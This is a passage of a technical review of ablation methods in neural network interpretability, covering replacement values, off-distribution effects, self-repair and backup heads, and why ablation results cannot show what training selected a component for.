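| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0.00 |

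Zeroing ruined six of the 17 models, leaving them with perplexities in the thousands or far higher. Three more got much worse, and the other eight barely changed. Even within Gemma 2, the 2-billion-parameter version lost 2.54 nats and the 9-billion-parameter version only 0.11. Owen and colleagues noticed that zeroing tends to do the most harm in models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and vanish at the end. But Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern, and they found no reliable way to predict the damage. Sun and colleagues' result for LLaMA2-7B held up, though the perplexity was about 9,000 instead of infinite.

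Mean replacement was usually harmless, but not always. These figures come from texts that begin with a special start marker. Without the marker, zeroing the massive activations in Gemma-3-12B raised perplexity from 14.35 to 15.87, and setting them to their means raised it to 14.91. Measured in nats, mean ablation did more than a third as much damage as zero ablation.

The result of a mean ablation also depends on which token positions are averaged. Owen and colleagues averaged the massive activations at the first token separately from those at later tokens because their sizes differ so much. If someone instead averaged one of LLaMA2-7B's massive entries over every token of a 4,096-token text, with 2,557 at the first token and values near zero elsewhere, the mean would be about 0.6. Putting that mean at the first token would be almost the same as zeroing it, and would presumably wreck the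 model.

### A case where zero does less harm

Zeroing sometimes does less damage than substituting the mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. They disabled more and more of these maps, setting them either to zero or to their average values, and found that zeroing did significantly less harm.

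The likely reason is that zero was an ordinary value in these networks. They used the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature map is often zero wherever its pattern is absent. For example, a unit might output 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, with a mean of 1. Zero ablation changes nothing on nine images out of ten. Mean ablation changes the unit's output on every image, and on most of them it inserts a faint false signal that the pattern is present. The mean is closer to the unit's actual outputs on average (an average squared change of 9, compared with 10 for zero), but the unit never outputs that value.

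In LLaMA2-7B, zero was an unnatural value for a massive activation and the mean was typical, but the reverse was probably true in these image classifiers. Before any ablation, it is sensible to plot the component's activations and see whether the replacement value falls among them.

### Off-distribution damage

An internal state is off-distribution if the network doesn't produce it on ordinary inputs. Training never adjusted later layers to handle such a state, so the damage can come more from their reaction to it than from the loss of anything the component supplied.

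Mistral-7B-v0.3, in the table above, shows how large this effect can be. A network with no information could assign equal probability to all 32,768 tokens in the model's vocabulary, which would give a loss of 10.4 nats per token. With its massive activations zeroed, the model's loss was 17.1 nats. It was confidently predicting the wrong tokens, and missing information can't by itself explain a loss higher than equal probabilities would give.

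A replacement value taken from another input can still produce an unnatural state, because a value that is natural on its own may not fit with the values around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's ordinary states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes, which contains every combination of its points' coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in real networks, and all three produced states outside the natural range.

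If the abnormal part of a state lies in directions that later layers do not use, the output stays the same, and Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless. They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. A standard intervention turns a class B input into class A, but in one of the two cases it does so only by switching on the third unit, which never fires on an ordinary input of either class. A researcher would get the expected answer without learning how the network normally produces it.

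Measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones may not reliably catch such cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. They then tested whether distance could identify the interventions that reached the right answer through a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, which is worse than chance, and no higher than 0.62 on any task.

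It is less clear how often this happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the search for an intervention had to avoid the directions that the model normally uses. The check can also miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal. Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to change an answer to a particular alternative, so their percentages don't apply directly to ablation.

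A control experiment in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) gives more direct evidence about ablation. Kousar and Zia took the change that each mean ablation makes to the residual stream, shuffled its entries, and compared the effect of this scrambled change with that of the real ablation. The scrambled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but has no systematic relation to what the component computed. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, we can learn little from the damage about the component's own contribution.

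In the smallest of three MambaVision image classifiers, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Scrambled changes had almost the same effect, with an average difference of 0.016 points, small enough to be chance. Single blocks matter so little in this network that there is little damage to explain. When Kousar and Zia ablated all six of its attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for scrambled changes. What the blocks computed therefore did matter, although ablating them one at a time hardly showed it. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations and scrambled changes often had different effects, and not always in the expected direction. Scrambling the change at the first layer lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by 1.4.

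Resampling didn't remove the problem there either. It did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. This is expected if the damage depends on the size of the change, since resampled values are typically $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from the original values as the mean is.

### A cancelling pair

Even a replacement that is entirely normal for the component can give a misleading result. Suppose a network has to predict a number $y$, and most of it computes $y$ exactly. One further component adds a quantity $z(x)$ to the output, and another subtracts it. This quantity might be the length of the previous sentence, or anything else that has no bearing on $y$. For the task it is pure noise, with mean 0 and variance 4. The output is

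$$\hat{y} = y + z(x) - z(x) = y,$$

so with half squared error, $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, the intact network has a loss of zero.

Setting the first component to zero changes the output to $y - z(x)$ and raises the loss to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 2$. Zeroing only the second changes the output to $y + z(x)$, which also raises the loss to 2. Zeroing both leaves $y$ and does not raise the loss.

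Mean ablation gives the same loss as zero ablation, because the mean of $z$ is zero. Optimal ablation does too. Replacing the first component with a constant $a$ gives a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + 4)$, which is lowest at $a = 0$, where it is again 2. Resampling raises the loss above 2.

| Replacement | Damage, first only | Damage, second only | Damage, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or optimal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
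| Resampled, a different input for each component | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Resampled, the same other input for both | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each component looks important under every method in the table, and removing either one alone does make the network perform worse. But each is necessary only because the other is present. Neither helps predict $y$, and a network that had never had them would perform just as well.

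If $z$ had a mean of 3 instead of 0, zeroing one component would cause damage of $\tfrac{1}{2}(9 + 4) = 6.5$, while mean ablation would still cause damage of 2. Mean ablation preserves the component's constant contribution, as it did for massive activations, but it still leaves the other component's variation uncancelled.

Real networks are more likely to contain components that partially cancel than pairs that cancel exactly. Suppose the second component subtracts only 80% of $z$, which gives the intact network a loss of 0.08. Ablating the first component alone increases the loss by 1.20, and ablating the second alone increases it by 1.92, so each looks essential. But ablating both lowers the loss by 0.08, which means that together they make the network slightly worse.

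*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found signs of opposing contributions in language models. The experiment kept only the components that seemed responsible for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when it came from another input. Part of the reason is that zeroing everything else also removes components that push against the prediction, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model. This suggests that some of what a component contributes may serve to offset other components, though it doesn't show that any two cancel exactly.

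A researcher can find a cancelling pair by ablating both components together, though this takes many more experiments. The attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs, and cancellation can involve more than two components.

### What a large damage figure says about necessity

When an ablation does a lot of damage, the safest conclusion is that this network performs worse on these inputs with this replacement in place. Calling the component functionally necessary is a stronger claim, because it means the network needs something the component supplies to do the task.

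A component might supply the network with a constant or with information about the input. If replacing its output with zero does great damage but replacing it with the mean does almost none, the network needs a value near the mean, and the input-dependent part hardly matters. To establish that the information matters, a researcher has to show that even the best constant replacement does great damage. A single harmless constant is enough to show that the network can do without the information on the inputs tested, while many harmful constants may only mean that the researcher hasn't yet found a good one. Optimal ablation is useful mainly because it searches for the least damaging constant, which could disprove the claim that the information matters.

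A component can pass this test and still be useless for the task, as both components in the cancelling pair are. Small damage is also hard to interpret, because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component.

A component that is necessary for one task may also be necessary for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the heads and MLP layers that five language models used for each of six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. Ablating a task's own set usually hurt that task much more than ablating random components did. But with one of their two selection methods, ablating the sets for the other five tasks hurt it almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Much of the damage came from MLP layers that were necessary for every task. These experiments used zero ablation, but the conclusions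 held with mean ablation, so the choice of zero doesn't explain the result. When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead, ablating a task's own set reduced performance on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's set.

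## Self-repair and backup components

If ablating a component does little damage, the component may contribute little, or other parts of the network may be compensating for its loss. In self-repair, later components change their outputs within the same forward pass and offset part of the ablation's effect. Some of these later components are backup components, which contribute little in the intact network and take over when another component is missing.

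### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) unexpectedly found the best-known backup components while working out, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Anna giving Tom a bag. The right continuation is the indirect object, the recipient's name. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's, where logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

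Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend mainly to the correct name and copy it to the output. Ablating all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, instead of ruining the model's performance as expected. Other heads had started to supply the name. They selected the eight heads with the most direct influence on the answer after the ablation and called them backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

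*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment on its own set of sentences, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Single ablations therefore understate the importance of both groups, because the backups replace the name movers when those are removed, and removing the backups does little while the name movers still work. Single ablations had the opposite fault in the cancelling pair described earlier, where each component looked essential but removing both did no harm.

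A backup can be impossible to detect by examining one component at a time in the intact network. Suppose component P outputs 1, a later component B outputs 1 minus P's output, and a third component, N, always outputs 0. In the intact network, B and N both output 0, and ablating either one changes nothing. If they write in the same direction, a small change to either output would also have the same effect on the answer. Their outputs differ only when P is ablated, because B then outputs 1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this in general and proposes measuring each component's ablation effect twice, once with the primary components present and once with them removed. Ranking heads by the increase in this effect separated GPT-2 small's eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665.

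Small damage can also come from ordinary redundancy, where several components do the same job all along. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured gain from induction. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a wider group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1%. These figures don't show whether the other heads changed when the five were ablated or had been doing the same work from the start.

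### The Hydra effect

To detect self-repair, we need to know what a component contributes before anyone ablates it. One measure is its direct effect, the amount its output adds to a token's logit without passing through any later component. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, this is easy to calculate:

$$\text{DE}_c = \frac{w_y^\top h_c(x)}{S},$$

where $h_c(x)$ is the component's output, $w_y$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of token $y$, and $S$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when all later layers run as usual on the altered stream. The total effect includes every response from later components, while the direct effect leaves them out.

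In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with outputs resampled from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top prediction. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer might also disrupt later layers.

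When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more. They named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew severed heads. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, but even there the later layers together restored only about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also quite regular at some depths. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later response across prompts.

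Part of this restoration came from late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top prediction in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. When an ablation removes an attention layer that promotes the prediction, the late MLP layers lower the logit less, so it falls by less than the attention layer's direct effect. Attention layers supplied more of the response to early ablations, but almost all of the response to an ablation at layer 23 came from reduced erasure.

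Erasure and replacement can look identical in an ablation experiment. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later component adds $f$. In pure erasure, $f$ is −1 when the first component is present and 0 when it is missing, so the total is always 0. In pure replacement, $f$ is 0 when the first component is present and 1 when it is missing, so the total is always 1. Ablating the first component does no damage in either case, even though in the intact network its contribution is cancelled under erasure and makes up the whole total under replacement.

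### Self-repair in individual heads

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and defined the amount of self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where each change is the ablated value minus the intact value, and the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5 and resampling its output reduces this to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = -0.5$. With no response from the rest of the network, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits, or 60% of the head's direct effect. If it falls by 0.7 instead, the result is −0.2, which means that later components have started to do worse.

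Rushing and Nanda applied this formula to every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the text used to train it. For many heads, the network repaired some of the loss on average but rarely all of it, so ablating them still lowered the logit noticeably. The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token. The network might make up for almost none of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. We therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the network repairs a fixed share of the loss.

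Some of the repair doesn't involve any later head or neuron, because removing a component can shrink the divisor used in normalisation and so magnify everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor in the intact network, $S'$ the divisor after the ablation, and nothing comes after the ablated head except the final normalisation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

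If the intact logit is 10 and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$, ablating the earlier head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The self-repair is 0.19 logits, although no other component has changed its output. The benefit to the prediction is smaller, however, because rescaling also enlarges the logits of rival tokens. If the correct token leads its nearest rival by 1 logit, a 2% rescaling adds only 0.02 to that lead.

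Ablating a head usually does shrink the divisor on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, probably because other components are pushing the residual stream in the same direction. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many heads and models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication. The estimate covers only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to stop extreme values from dominating the average.

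They also traced erasure to individual neurons. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved often changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Self-repair in larger models

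In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect-object task and divided the repair into exact parts. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, and adjusted the ablations to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each. They then measured how much each part of the network restored. One part of the repair was copy suppression, in which certain heads attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Figures below are in logits, and a negative loss means the correct name's lead grew.

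| Model | Contribution removed | Restored by weaker copy suppression | Restored by other heads and MLPs | Restored by normalisation | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
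| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

These heads made similar direct contributions in all the models, but the rest of the network compensated for more of their removal in the three smaller ones. The remaining loss alone would therefore make the heads look useless in the smaller models and quite useful in the larger ones. Even among models with complete self-repair, the mechanism differed. Weaker copy suppression accounted for most of the repair in the 410-million-parameter model and none of it in the 1-billion-parameter model.

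Backups still matter in the largest model, despite the small net figures. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation in Pythia-12B while holding 34 responding heads at their normal outputs, the loss rose from 0.581 to 0.878, slightly more than the contribution they had removed. They suggest, but haven't tested, that other heads' responses partly cancel the helpful ones. The decline in repair with size may also be specific to this task. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating the five strongest induction heads did the least harm in GPT-2 large, at 3.6%, and almost as little in GPT-2 medium.

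### Whether training selected self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect surprising because it protects the network from ablations, which don't occur in ordinary use, so the parameters involved would seem to be wasted. Training could have selected a component as a backup only if compensating for a missing component lowered the training loss. If no component is ever missing during training, compensation doesn't affect the loss, and the gradient doesn't favour it. So either something in training imitated ablation, or self-repair arose as a side effect of something else.

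Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, as a possible cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Training this way favors networks that still work when parts are missing. But the Chinchilla model also showed self-repair, although its developers had used neither dropout nor any method that randomly skips layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout. Dropout usually zeroes scattered activations, so it does little to prepare a network for losing three whole heads at once.

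Another possibility, which McGrath and colleagues described as conjecture, is that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, and this "natural dropout" favors networks that can compensate. Compensating would help only while a component was broken, so breakages would have to be frequent enough to build the backup and then maintain it. McGrath and colleagues did not measure how often breakages happen.

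Networks can become robust to some kinds of disruption without being trained on them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on undamaged number sequences and then tested them on corrupted ones. Their main model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. This result makes it more plausible that self-repair is a side effect, but doesn't show that it is, because recovering from a damaged input is a different problem from recovering from a missing head.

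The rescaling done by normalisation is one such side effect, since training didn't have to build anything new for it. But it accounts for only part of the repair, between about 3% and 18% in the Pythia models above. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put its share of the responses they checked in four newer models at no more than 4.5%. However, they mostly swapped a component's signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream as deletion does.

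Much of the remaining repair could come from components that are useful in the intact network for other reasons. Rushing and Nanda point out that GPT-2 small's backup heads copy names on some ordinary text even when the name movers are in place. The loss could have shaped them for that text, in which case their response to an ablation on the indirect-object task would need no separate explanation. In Rushing and Nanda's account, the stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. When a head does a job, later heads that could do the same job receive a signal that it is done. Ablating the first head removes that signal, so a later head does the job instead.

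Two of their experiments support this idea. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The more of a GPT-2 medium head's output they added to its own input, the further its direct effect fell. But Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token are not repaired, so the account may apply only to some functions.

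Erasure may also be useful in an intact network. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the right name, and speculated that these reduce the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just written, on nearly all tokens and without any ablation. When they doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer in some cases wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which amounts to self-repair.

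This pattern was absent 5% of the way through the training of OLMo 7B, appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger despite weight decay. We would expect this if the opposition lowers the loss on ordinary text, but these observations don't prove that it does. The two families without the pattern were GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these models may lack it because their designs include dropout.

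Ahmad and colleagues tested more directly whether compensating components switch on after an ablation or were responding all along. They asked models whether statements were true or false and gradually changed the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the signal, 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is its opposite. They proposed that a later unit's contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

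$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $b = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the unit contributes −0.3 in the intact network and 0.2 once the signal is gone. An ablation study would record 0.5 logits of self-repair, even though the unit follows the same rule in both cases. A dormant backup's contribution would instead stay constant until the signal became weak enough to switch it on.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others reasonably well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, the release of opposition already present, but this goes further than their evidence. They chose units whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood, and on the indirect-object task only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

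Even so, the evidence favours the view that self-repair is a by-product of useful structure rather than something training selected for. The responses that compensate for an ablation also operate in the intact network, where the loss can act on them, and the competing explanations require training to imitate ablation in a way that nobody has demonstrated. Self-repair can still become useful after training by limiting the damage when engineers compress a model. Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

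## Why reliance on a component does not show that training selected it

Even if a researcher measures ablation damage perfectly, with no distortion from the replacement value or from self-repair, the result doesn't show that training built the component for the job it now does.

Biologists who delete genes face the same problem. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, separate three questions about a stretch of DNA: whether it has any detectable effect on the organism, whether that effect now helps the organism survive and reproduce, and whether past selection for that effect helps explain why the DNA is there. Deleting the DNA can answer the first question and sometimes the second, but the third needs other evidence. They give the example of noses, which hold up glasses, although nobody thinks they evolved to do so.

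### The argument

For a trained network, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Ablation damage depends only on the final weights, the inputs (with their correct answers) and the replacement value.
2. Different training histories can end in the same final weights.
3. In some of those histories the loss built the component for its present role, and in others it did not.
4. So no ablation of the final network can show, without further assumptions, whether the loss built the component for its present role.

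The first premise follows from the definition of damage. The formula for $\Delta(c;\, \theta, \mathcal{D}, r)$ contains one set of weights and no record of how training reached them. Ablating components in every possible combination doesn't add that record, since each result still depends on the same weights. Optimal ablation doesn't add it either, because the researcher finds the best constant from those weights and inputs. Ablating earlier checkpoints does use information about training that the final network doesn't supply.

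If two training histories end in the same weights, every ablation gives the same result in both, so any rule that infers selection from ablation results must give both the same verdict. If training selected the component in only one history, the rule is wrong about one of them. A single example of such a pair is therefore enough to prove that no such rule is always correct.

### Two weights and three histories

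Take a network with one hidden unit. It multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $w$ to get the unit's activation, then multiplies that by a second weight $u$ to get the output:

$$h = wx, \qquad \hat{y} = uh = uwx.$$

The correct answer is $x$ itself, the mean of $x^2$ is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The average loss is then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(uwx - x)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - uw)^2,$$

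and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -(1-uw)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-uw)\,u.$$

In the first history, we freeze $w$ at 1 and train $u$ from 0 by gradient descent. With learning rate $\alpha$, each step changes $u$ to $u + \alpha(1-u)$, which multiplies its distance from 1 by $1-\alpha$. When $\alpha = 0.1$, $u$ is within 0.00003 of 1 after 100 steps. When $\alpha = 1$, it reaches exactly 1 in one step.

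In the second history, we freeze $u$ at 1 and train $w$ from 0. The same equation applies with $w$ in place of $u$, so $w$ also rises to 1.

Both histories end with $u = w = 1$ and a loss of zero. In both, setting the hidden unit to zero makes the output zero and raises the loss to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 0.5$, so the damage is 0.5. Mean ablation, resampling and every other replacement must also give matching results, because the finished networks are identical.

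The histories differ in whether the loss shaped the hidden unit's input weight, $w$. In the first, $w$ was 1 before training began and would have been 1 under any loss, and training built only the unit's output weight. In the second, $w$ rose from 0 to 1 because raising it lowered the loss, and without that gradient it would have stayed at 0. On the counterfactual definition given earlier, $w$ is co-opted in the first history and selected in the second.

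In a third history, training builds a structure for one task, and the structure is later co-opted for another. Suppose the network starts with an extra output, $vwx$, with $v = 1$, and the loss at first depends only on this output. Training raises $w$ from 0 to 1. We then remove the extra output, freeze $w$, and train $u$ from 0 to 1 on the original task. The final weights are again $u = w = 1$.

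| History | Why $w$ is 1 | Why $u$ is 1 | Damage from zeroing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ frozen, $u$ trained | It started there | The loss raised it | 0.5 |
| $u$ frozen, $w$ trained | The loss raised it, through the present output | It started there | 0.5 |
| Extra output first | The loss raised it, through an output that no longer exists | The loss raised it | 0.5 |

The example also works when both weights are trained at once, as developers normally do. The slope for $w$ is proportional to $u$, so $w$ does not change while $u$ is 0. With a learning rate of 1, $u$ goes from 0 to 1 in the first step and the loss falls to zero, so $w$ never moves. If training starts instead from $w = 0$ and $u = 1$, only $w$ moves, and the final weights are exactly the same.

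With a small learning rate and no freezing, the final weights do differ. Very small steps leave $w^2 - u^2$ almost unchanged, so a run that starts at $w = 1$ and $u = 0$ ends near $w = 1.27$ and $u = 0.79$, and a run that starts at $w = 0$ and $u = 1$ ends with these values swapped. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling still do the same damage in both networks, because the results depend only on the product $uw$, which is 1 in each. Someone who inspected the weights could notice the imbalance between $w$ and $u$, but would need to know something about the starting weights to interpret it.

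Language models can carry traces of their training history too. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another. A linear classifier on the model's activations could then distinguish facts about entities learned early from facts about entities learned late, with about 90% accuracy. The argument above is therefore limited to ablation, since other measurements on a finished model may reveal more about its past. But the researchers needed to know the training order to fit their classifier, and knowing when a model learned a fact doesn't explain why a component has its present form.

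### The premises in larger networks

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, reproduced something close to the first history on a larger scale. They left every attention and MLP weight in a two-layer transformer at its random starting value and trained only the embeddings and the final prediction layer. With a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, these networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including ten-digit addition and looking up the value that followed a given marker earlier in a list. With a stream only 16 wide, accuracy on the lookup task was 7.5%. Zhong and Andreas argue that the wide networks succeed because training steers the inputs into a few directions in which the random weights already perform the task.

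On the lookup task, a first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the final marker to the matching value. Induction heads in fully trained transformers work in much the same way. The task requires moving information between tokens, so the network must rely on its heads, even though training never changed the heads' weights.

Training shaped the heads' attention pattern by shaping the embeddings they receive, but it did not shape the heads' weights. A defender of selection who claims that training selected "the head" has to specify which of these they mean, and ablating the head removes the effects of both.

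Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze less of the network, fixing only the query and key weights, which produce the attention scores. These models reached 97.01% on a similar lookup task, compared with 100% for fully trained ones, and also formed induction heads. On Wikipedia text their loss was 3.07 nats, against 2.78 with full training, so learned queries and keys do help. In an ordinary model the loss does act on these weights. The experiment shows only that a head can become useful even when the weights that determine where it attends were never trained.

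It is harder to show that two different training histories of a large network end in exactly the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, looked for substitute minibatches that would produce nearly the same weight updates as the original training data. They concluded that non-overlapping datasets can lead to the same model, so the weights alone can't prove which data a developer used. But Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that the mismatches from such substitutions are often orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between reruns of the same training. An exact match in a large network therefore remains a theoretical possibility. Even a perfect substitution might not change what training selected a component for,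 if the component plays the same role in processing the replacement texts.

The argument requires only that two histories can produce networks whose ablation results agree, even if the networks themselves differ. The unfrozen two-weight networks, for example, have different weights but matching ablation results.

The third history is also plausible. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studied features that don't help a model predict the immediate next token. In a model trained on the board game Othello, it attributed such features to parts of the gradient that serve other purposes, such as preparing information for later predictions. Optimizing the loss produced these features, but someone who looked only at the next move would misjudge why.

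### Saphra's two essays

In two essays, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argued against inferring a component's origin from the finished model. The first, *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), appeared in The Gradient, an online magazine. The title refers to methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She writes that Europeans thought for centuries that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honouring a guest, and that it took an evolutionary view to recognise that the bird was being tricked. She thinks researchers tell similarly pleasing stories about networks, when an interpretable pattern in a trained model may be vestigial or a by-product of training.

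In the essay, Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions and that some facts can be established from a finished model alone, such as which input property activates a neuron. She proposes only that researchers repeat the analysis at several checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense.

Her second essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, deals with ablation more directly. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have elaborate markings. Later evidence showed that these markings help the bird tell its own eggs from those of a parasitic finch, though naturalists had first taken them for camouflage. Saphra's AI example is a set of attention heads in BERT, an older language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Each head attends to a particular grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found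 that pruning such heads hurt the model more than pruning others, which seemed to show that the model used them for grammar.

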